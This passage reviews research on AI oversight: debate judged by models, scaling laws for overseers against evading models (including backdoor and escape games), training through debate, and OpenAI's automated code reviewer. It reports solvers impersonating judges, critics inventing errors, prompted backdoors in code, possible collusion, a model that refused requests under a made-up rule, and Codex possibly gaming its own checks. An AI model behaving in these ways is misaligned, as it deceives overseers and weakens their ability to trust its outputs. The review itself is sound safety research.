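Partial checking sometimes misled the judges. In about 60% of the cases where checking turned the larger judge's right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention any dispute. The correct reply was "not addressed", but the checker returned "no", and the honest debater lost credibility over a detail.

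In about 80% of such cases, the smaller judge's mistake was to check a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the checker confirmed the claim, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. People in Recchia and colleagues' experiment may have made a similar mistake when they became more confident in wrong answers after looking things up.

The first problem is partly the checker's fault, and a better checker might prevent it. The second would remain even with a perfect checker, because the judge has to choose which claims matter. Checking more claims may solve both problems, but the result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other figures comes from 318. If the dishonest side's true chance of winning were still 5.3%, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight.

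The figure of 1.9% is also suspiciously good. A judge that knows nothing about a fictional world should have trouble telling an invented fact from a real one. In the sample debate published with the results, the dishonest debater conceded several of its opponent's main facts and argued only about what they meant. A debater willing to invent facts would probably have won more often when the judge could not check anything. In that case, letting the judge check facts might have helped.

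### Model judges in adversarial debates

Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments much more than they helped model judges. The table shows how often six models were right before and after reading the debates.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
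| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Gemma ended up slightly below what guessing would give.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people but not weaker models. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the models started at around 85% accuracy or higher and the people at 41%. A judge who is usually right has more correct answers to be talked out of than errors to fix. If debate had corrected and misled Claude Sonnet 4 at the same rates as people, its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to about 77%, close to the 79% it actually reached. But GPT-5.2 started from the same level and improved, so starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference between people and models.

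The researchers also instructed the judge models to hold a true or false general belief before the debate, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. When instructed to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, falling from 13% to 8%. The debate may have failed to persuade the model, or the model may have been following its instructions by playing someone who is hard to persuade.

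When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, its accuracy was 51% before the debate and 54% after it, which is not a significant gain, and seven copies did no better. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges tended to give in to the majority, and in panels of identical models, they did so more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. But in mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. These results support mixing model families, which Elasky and colleagues had not done.

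### As the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap between judge and debater grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, the Houdini. Each model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo ratings come from chess, and they convert to a chance of winning as follows:

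chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena to measure how much performance in each role improves with general capability.

They used these trends to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the initially trusted overseer's. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, all of which must succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

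| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right 50% of the time by guessing, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate therefore means that debate barely helps the judge at this gap. All the figures fall further as the gap grows. They are extrapolated from models from 2025 or earlier, and the debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections, so the exact values are not reliable.

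The underlying trends are more encouraging for debate. On three of the four collections of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at making the judge choose wrongly. Engels and colleagues expected this, since the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one. If the pattern holds for stronger models, improving the judge would help more than limiting the debaters. But it also means better debaters did not help the judge, whereas they did in Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories.

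Of the four games, the backdoor game most closely resembles catching misleading errors in code. A model had to alter a working program so that it still passed its tests but failed on one secret input, and the Guard had to say whether the program contained a backdoor. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than the working ones from weaker models. The models were prompted to write backdoors and had not been trained against a Guard, so such training could still teach them to hide backdoors better.

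## Training a model through debate

In the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training is a much harder test of the judge because it can reward a model for finding the judge's mistakes.

### When a model's verdict is the reward

Zhou shows that a model trained without an opponent can learn to approve more of its own answers without becoming more accurate. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and then trained on those judgments. Its accuracy was low because the required answer format left little room for reasoning. Training raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Requiring unanimous approval from a panel of models from three families helped only partly. The panel still approved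 65% of the wrong answers on average, up from 44% before training.

It helped far more to make the judge commit to its own answer first. When Zhou merely told the judge to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit before using the answer in front of it, it accepted 1%. A judge that works independently, and accepts only answers that match its own, can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

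false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is for the problems that the other model got wrong. In Zhou's experiment the limit was about 7%, because the judge could solve nearly all of these problems itself. The limit gives little protection when the judge can't do the task, which is the situation scalable oversight is for.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on the same problems against eight different judges. The judges approved more and more answers, but average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. One judge with three billion parameters increased its approval rate for the smaller model's answers from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, approval rose less, from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not change. Even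 so, this judge approved a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The models fooled a judge less when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. Wang wanted to know whether this initial skill matters more than the gap in ability between judge and model, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained, so the experiment gives little evidence about weak judges paired with strong models.

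### Earlier training games

The 2021 paper *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* had already added an opponent to training. It describes a game between a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited verifier. The prover argues for an answer whether or not the answer is right, and the verifier learns which arguments to trust. The game has good solutions if the verifier commits to a strategy first or both sides choose at the same time, but it can go wrong if the prover commits first.

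In OpenAI's version, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model plays two provers. The helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" one tries to convince it with wrong solutions. Training a model to be easy to check can make it less accurate, so *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the original solver unchanged and trains a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. In both versions, the verifier learns from examples with known answers, so the method needs labels at least for training.

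Early work on debate training used the QuALITY stories and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Anthropic reported on such experiments in 2023, with a judge that also learned from questions with known answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by having them argue against copies of themselves, and reported that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. This result doesn't show whether a model trained this way gives better answers of its own.

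### DeepMind's game

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested training through debate on a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using competition-style mathematics problems. The same model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role.

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic sees the solution but not the private reasoning, and writes a critique. Depending on the run, it may use up to 50, 100 or 150 words.
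3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favor. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favor the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques that run over the limit receive a small penalty. The judge stays fixed during training, and the researchers use the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set the reward.

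They compared this game with two others. The baseline has no critic, and the judge sees only the solution. In the other, an answer checker replaces the judge, which gives a rough ceiling for what a perfect judge could achieve.

The judge model can solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge, so the judge is the weaker model for most of the run, though not by a wide margin.

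After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response from the debate. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate, so Kenton and colleagues don't mind in principle if it lies, as long as the solver's answers get better. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side as strongly as possible.

### With and without a critic

In the baseline, the reward kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. The solver had learned to add remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic, as if someone had already checked the work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

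With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonation and the other worst behaviours did not appear.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The share of the performance gap recovered is therefore

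(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This figure is quite uncertain, because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, the share would be 23%. The ceiling comes from one training run, and the other two figures from three and four runs. Kenton and colleagues point out that their statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the advantage look more certain than it is.

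They consider it more important that debate's accuracy stays close to its peak as training continues. To get the baseline's 72.6%, a developer has to stop training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires the true answers. A developer without them would see the reward keep rising, have no reason to stop, and probably train too long. Comparing the two peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would probably be in practice.

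This advantage is smaller if the developer can get some labels. With 300 labeled problems, the developer could measure accuracy during training with a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is enough to notice a collapse in accuracy and go back to an earlier version of the model, but not to tell 72.6% from 74.7%.

Part of the difference may also come from slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, with or without a critic. Running the baseline at the lower rate would show how much this matters.

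Some evidence suggests that the solver had converged and was not just learning slowly. The researchers had solvers play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Solvers stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through training, and critics stopped somewhat earlier. The models also did not obviously cycle between strategies, which Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

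### Weaker judges and bad instructions

To test whether debate matters more when the judge is weaker, Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. This left it barely able to solve problems alone. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the weakened judge faster than it had the normal one. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver write a rebuttal slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

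Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from further speeches after the first critique, but their debaters were not being trained. A critic in training can learn to bluff, and a rebuttal gives the solver a chance to expose the bluff. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The rebuttals were not very informative either, and used capital letters and accusations against the critic. Still, the judge appeared to pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw both the critique and the rebuttal.

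The researchers also told the solver to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to roughly the same peak as with normal instructions, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than defending a wrong answer. This happened with and without a critic, and the critic again made the judge more robust. With the weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead as well. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in a debate without these instructions.

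That is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. The model had no aim of its own to protect, and could learn to ignore the instruction. A model with a hidden aim might give correct answers during training because they earn reward, and keep the aim. Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two copies of a model that is already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and to prevent them from becoming so.

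### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently treated length as a sign of substance. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capitals, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They became more aggressive when the limit was 150 words. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

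Under the standard instructions, the critic's first duty was to the truth, and it was supposed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A successful concession raises r and so lowers the critic's reward, which is 1 − r. Critics told to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Some of their objections were valid, such as pointing out a skipped step, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

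A word limit is a crude solution. A critic can point out in one sentence that `open_safe` will open `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, but it might need several paragraphs to explain an error spread across a long proof.

The judge may also limit what a critic can achieve. In a side experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn how to convince it.

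Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

Exploits also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward was based on true answers, the model earned much more of it on problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was small when the reward came from the judge. A trick that works on the judge can be used on almost any question, while a method for counting paths through a grid helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that even a few exploitable problems in the training data could have a large effect.

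Debate also takes more training steps to reach peak performance and makes the software more complicated. Because one model plays both roles, learning to criticize may interfere with learning to solve. Using two models would avoid this but double the memory needed.

### A similar game with different results

A smaller training experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had different results. It used a similar game on easier competition problems, with a Qwen3 model as solver and critic and Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracy of a model trained without a critic and one trained on true answers. But the judge got much worse, because critics learned to condemn every solution in strong language and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the solver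 could rebut the critique and the critic could then respond. Critics learned to agree at first and attack in this final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can improve even while its judge deteriorates, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and needs only a difference in reward between good and bad ones. Suppose a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still ten times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. But the signal becomes noisier, and it disappears if the judge rejects everything.

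Several differences could explain why the judge remained reliable in DeepMind's experiment but not in the smaller one. Critics in the smaller experiment could write up to 768 tokens, several times DeepMind's limit, and in the longer game they could answer the solver's rebuttal. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues consider this less realistic than their own set-up, in which the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions. The smaller experiment had one reported run per condition. Even the model without a critic kept improving, so the experiment did not test whether debate prevents a collapse.

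### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study debate training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers then imitated training by choosing the solutions that scored best and the critiques that did most damage. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

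(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top one is selected 2% of the time when n is 1 and 18% of the time when n is 10. Raising n therefore acts like training harder, and the researchers can raise it separately for the solver and the critic. The full set of about 52,500 texts cost around $500 per problem, so they tested only 28 problems in the main experiment, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

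On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference overall. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique added little in most settings. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge more material and averaging out its mistakes, and a critic that tries to win seems less necessary.

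This appears to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary tests, in which critics that did not learn did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both sides together is essential. Both findings could be right, because the solver in Arcadia Alignment's experiment can only choose among solutions it would have written anyway. In real training, a solver can gradually develop a way of writing that defeats one particular critic, and a critic that never changes cannot adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment notes that its selection method cannot reveal tricks that a model learns on one problem and applies to others. Neither result is firm, since Arcadia Alignment's comes from 28 problems and DeepMind's from preliminary runs that the researchers describe in one sentence.

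### When the judge learns too

Another experiment, from August 2026, tested whether debate beats consultancy on the images used in Irving and colleagues' original 2018 paper. That paper had compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. In the new experiment, the judge is a small network that sees 4 of an image's 36 squares. Either a consultant names what the image shows and picks all four squares, or two debaters take turns picking them. A computer searches for the best moves, so the players are as strong as the search allows.

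The researchers first used a judge that was trained on random squares and then kept fixed. As the consultant got better at choosing squares, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the image collection, because the consultant had found squares that misled it. With debate, accuracy stayed roughly level and ended 5 to 23 points higher than with consultancy. This resembles DeepMind's result, but averaging the judge's output over all possible sets of four squares worked almost as well as debate, which was never more than 3 points ahead. The opponent mainly kept the first player from using the rare squares that fool the judge.

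The researchers then let the judge learn from the games themselves, and debate lost its advantage over consultancy. On handwritten digits, when the judge could also see the first player's claim, its accuracy was 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate. Once the judge had learned how players choose their evidence, a single player could no longer easily exploit it, so adding an opponent made little difference.

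Judges in DeepMind's experiment did not learn either, so the critic may have helped there for the same reason. If so, it was protecting a judge with fixed weaknesses, which is useful but less than the original theory predicts. According to that theory, debate should let a judge settle questions that no amount of training would let it settle with one adviser. The image experiment is a poor test of this because its players can only choose what to show and can't explain anything. A written critique can do some of the judge's reasoning, for example by working out the input on which a program fails. A debate experiment with language models and a judge that also learns would be a better test.

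Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, show that a theoretical guarantee may not hold in training. They tried a newer form of debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, an estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover picks the one to examine next. Honest play wins in theory, but with models of one billion parameters and at most 100 rounds of training, the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou argue that larger models alone would not solve this. Their experiment can't settle that, because models this small struggle even to follow the rules (the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability).

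### Beyond mathematics

DeepMind's experiment covers only mathematics problems with a single final answer. The judge decided whether that answer was right, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer counted as a success. This also reduces debate's expected advantage, because if a critic finds a mistake in the reasoning, the judge has to work out whether the final answer is still correct, which may mean solving the problem.

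Kenton and colleagues want to extend debate to fuzzy tasks, such as writing quality and open-ended research, where success can't be checked automatically and even experts may disagree. An opponent may help less on these tasks because neither side can point to an error as clear as a wrong sum. Researchers also need a way to tell whether training has worked, and the team suggests using a more powerful model as a stand-in for ground truth.

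Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested such a stand-in for training that did not involve debate. They taught small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, trained chat models on the small judges' scores, and had the large model grade the results. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the usual reward hacking appeared and the large model's grades fell, but the grades rose to a very high level when the small judges reasoned first.

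When the researchers read the replies, they found that one chat model had learned to refuse requests, make up a rule that forbade them, and then state that the refusal was appropriate. This also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a public test of creative writing, it preferred the model's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A rising grade from a stronger model is therefore weak evidence that debate works on a fuzzy task, so people would also have to read a sample of the outputs. Even then, they might miss a subtle mistake in a research plan, which can be harder to recognize than a bogus refusal.

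## Automated code review at OpenAI

OpenAI's code reviewer is the best documented case of critique in everyday, large-scale use. When a person or an AI agent proposes a change to a program (a pull request), the reviewer reads the change and posts comments on suspected bugs. The author then decides what to fix before merging the change into the main version of the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the reviewer and how developers responded to it.

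### From changed lines to the whole repository

CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks than reviewing changes to a large project. Most earlier attempts at automated code review gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. A diff is quick to read, but many bugs come from how the new lines interact with code elsewhere. Suppose someone changes `open_safe` so that it returns `None` for a forbidden path instead of raising an error. If code in another file treats every call that raises no error as a success, the program will carry on as if the path had been opened. The new line looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to look at the other file to see the problem.

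OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository, meaning all of a project's files, and run code. With only the diff, meaning the changes under review, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. With these abilities, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI then trained its coding model, Codex, specifically for reviewing, which improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and the trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be wrong or trivial.

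Even experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was right, because they did not maintain the code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) says she several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. Many developers would have given up on the comment sooner.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more to the developer than it costs. They give this rule for its value:

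chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a bug creates 120 minutes of work if it gets through, and that a false alarm adds 20 minutes to the time spent checking it. One possible comment is that `open_safe` will open `/safedir_private/keys.txt`. Another is that, in a repaired version of the function, an attacker might still swap the file for a symbolic link after the function checks the path but before it opens the file. Whether anyone could do this depends on who can write to the directory, and the developer needs an hour to find out.

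| | Similarly named directory | Swapped file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 95% | 40% |
| Time to check | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Value in minutes | 114 − 5 − 1 = 108 | 48 − 60 − 12 = −24 |

Under this rule, the reviewer should make the first comment and leave out the second. In general, a comment is worth making if its chance of being right is above

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

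which is 18% for the first comment and 57% for the second. A bug that is slow to check has to clear a higher bar, and the reviewer will usually be less sure of it to begin with. Misleading errors are likely to have both problems.

Suppose a batch of changes contains 80 bugs like the first and 20 like the second. If the reviewer reports only the first kind, it catches 80% of the bugs, and 95% of its comments are right. To catch the other 20, it would have to make 50 more comments, 30 of them false, which would lower the share of right comments to about 75%. A team that values its developers' time would have the reviewer report only the first kind, and all 20 of the harder bugs would get through.

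The rule can favor commenting when the potential harm is large. If the swapped file could expose keys that take 1,000 minutes to replace, the second comment is worth 328 minutes. The outcome depends on how well the reviewer estimates the harm, which is difficult when it doesn't know what the program is for. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance an "opinionated guess" and let teams change it with written instructions. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes a separate security review that developers can request.

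OpenAI prioritized precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall because people bypass a slow or noisy tool, and then it catches nothing. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models frequently raise false alarms, judging correct code to violate its requirements.

### A different checker for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train Codex to write code, but with the opposite priorities. It wants to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms, much as Elasky and colleagues argue. Nobody has to read the objections, so the rule no longer includes the time spent checking them. With the other numbers unchanged, reporting the swapped file is then worth 36 minutes instead of −24.

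A check used in training can also draw on details about the task that a reviewer of real projects often lacks, such as exactly what the program must do. The reviewer then has to infer them from an incomplete description, and it will annoy people if it enforces requirements they never had.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and deployed review risks failure at both. If Codex were trained too hard to pass the checker, it might learn to write overly cautious or stylized code that is harder to review. Separate checkers may also help with the problem Wen and colleagues found, because training then doesn't directly favor errors that the deployed reviewer misses.

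The separation is only partial, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz also mentions that deployment data could provide an extra training signal. If that data included developers' reactions, a correct comment that a developer wrongly dismissed would count against the reviewer. Comments on subtle bugs would probably be penalized most.

### What OpenAI has reported

By late 2025, the reviewer ran on every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. In October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, and authors edited their code in response to 52.7% of comments. Trębacz and colleagues credit it with preventing several critical failures and catching problems that would have blocked product launches.

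The reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version, and 46% of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues do not give the share of human-written changes that received a comment, so it is unclear whether the reviewer comments on AI-written code more or less often.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its weekly number of internal pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, and warned that review can quickly become the bottleneck. It advised developers to write down what reviewers should look for in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the automated reviewer covered 58% of the project-specific requirements that experienced reviewers would notice, and 98% once someone had written them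 down.

That is a large gain, but it applies only to requirements that someone wrote down. The instructions can be wrong or out of date, and AI reviewers are poor at noticing this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to instruction files. Even with access to the full repository, they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised.

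### Bugs that get no comment

OpenAI's figures on edits and reactions measure the quality of the comments that the reviewer makes. They don't cover the 64% of fully AI-written changes on which it made no comments, so they would be the same even if every one of those changes contained a serious bug.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI reviewer can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are rated useful. The paper tested several AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Model judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems found about a third. Those systems used older models such as GPT-5.2 and couldn't run code, so OpenAI's reviewer might do much better, but its 80% positive reactions don't establish that it does.

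*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct independent evidence on OpenAI's reviewer, Codex. The study covered 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, which is close to OpenAI's own figure for edits. GitHub Copilot had a higher rate, 72.9%, but only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 89% of Codex's. Copilot more often commented on documentation or suggested another way of doing something.

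Unresolved comments aren't necessarily false alarms. Only about 7% of them received any reply, so it is usually impossible to know why a developer left a comment unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 of them, the developer said the suggestion was wrong, but in 114 the developer had accepted the suggestion without marking the comment as resolved.

Trębacz and colleagues did measure recall in one experiment. They took bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, and tested how well the current version could find them with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious ones using a small fraction of the tokens that Codex uses to write code. This supports the idea that checking a change can take less computation than writing it. Extra computation mainly reduced false alarms and made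 the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

But the test contains only bugs that people had already identified, so it doesn't measure how many others the reviewer misses. Recall on all bugs is likely to be lower than the reported figures. When the reviewer used more computation and reported something new, the researchers also couldn't tell whether it was right without asking people again.

Recall was also consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it dropped faster as the reviewer used less computation. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. One possible reason is that Codex tends to avoid bugs it can easily recognize, so the ones left in its code are harder for it to find.

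OpenAI's best indirect evidence on missed bugs is that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix. Unlike edits and reactions, this measure can include bugs that received no comment, though it leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet. Trębacz and colleagues give no numbers for the decline, which could have other causes, such as better coding models.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how counts of later fixes can mislead. It studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier overall. With new features as a control for general activity, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily have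 been chance. A similar comparison would make OpenAI's claim more convincing.

### The same model on both sides

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Codex might learn to "subtly game or avoid its own checks." They say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in code written by Codex and in code written by people. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and take this as a sign that oversight has not become much weaker.

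The comparison would show some problems, such as a sudden fall in useful comments on Codex's code. It is much less likely to reveal a shared blind spot. If Codex writes a kind of bug that it can't recognize, the reviewer makes no comment, and the share of comments that lead to an edit stays the same.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without a separate specification, the reviewer also has to infer from the code what it should do. In `open_safe`, for instance, the reviewer might take the `startswith` check to mean that the author wanted to allow every path beginning with `/safedir`.

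*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each of which contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The errors found by the two reviews also overlapped more when the same model did both (52%) than when different models did (37% to 46%).

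The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, so the apparent benefit of mixing models may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment also can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted.

### Bugs that human reviewers missed

The largest recent test of AI reviewers includes many bugs that human review had failed to stop. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging, and people discovered the rest only afterward. The AI reviewers could explore the repository and run code, and nobody told them that a bug was present. A panel of three models then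 judged whether any of a reviewer's first five comments identified the known bug.

The researchers tried GitHub Copilot's standard instructions, which call for only important findings, and a version that calls for more thorough comments.

| Model | Instructions | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs discovered afterward | Comments per change (second group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.8 |
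| Claude Opus 5 | Thorough | 79.9% | 62.4% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
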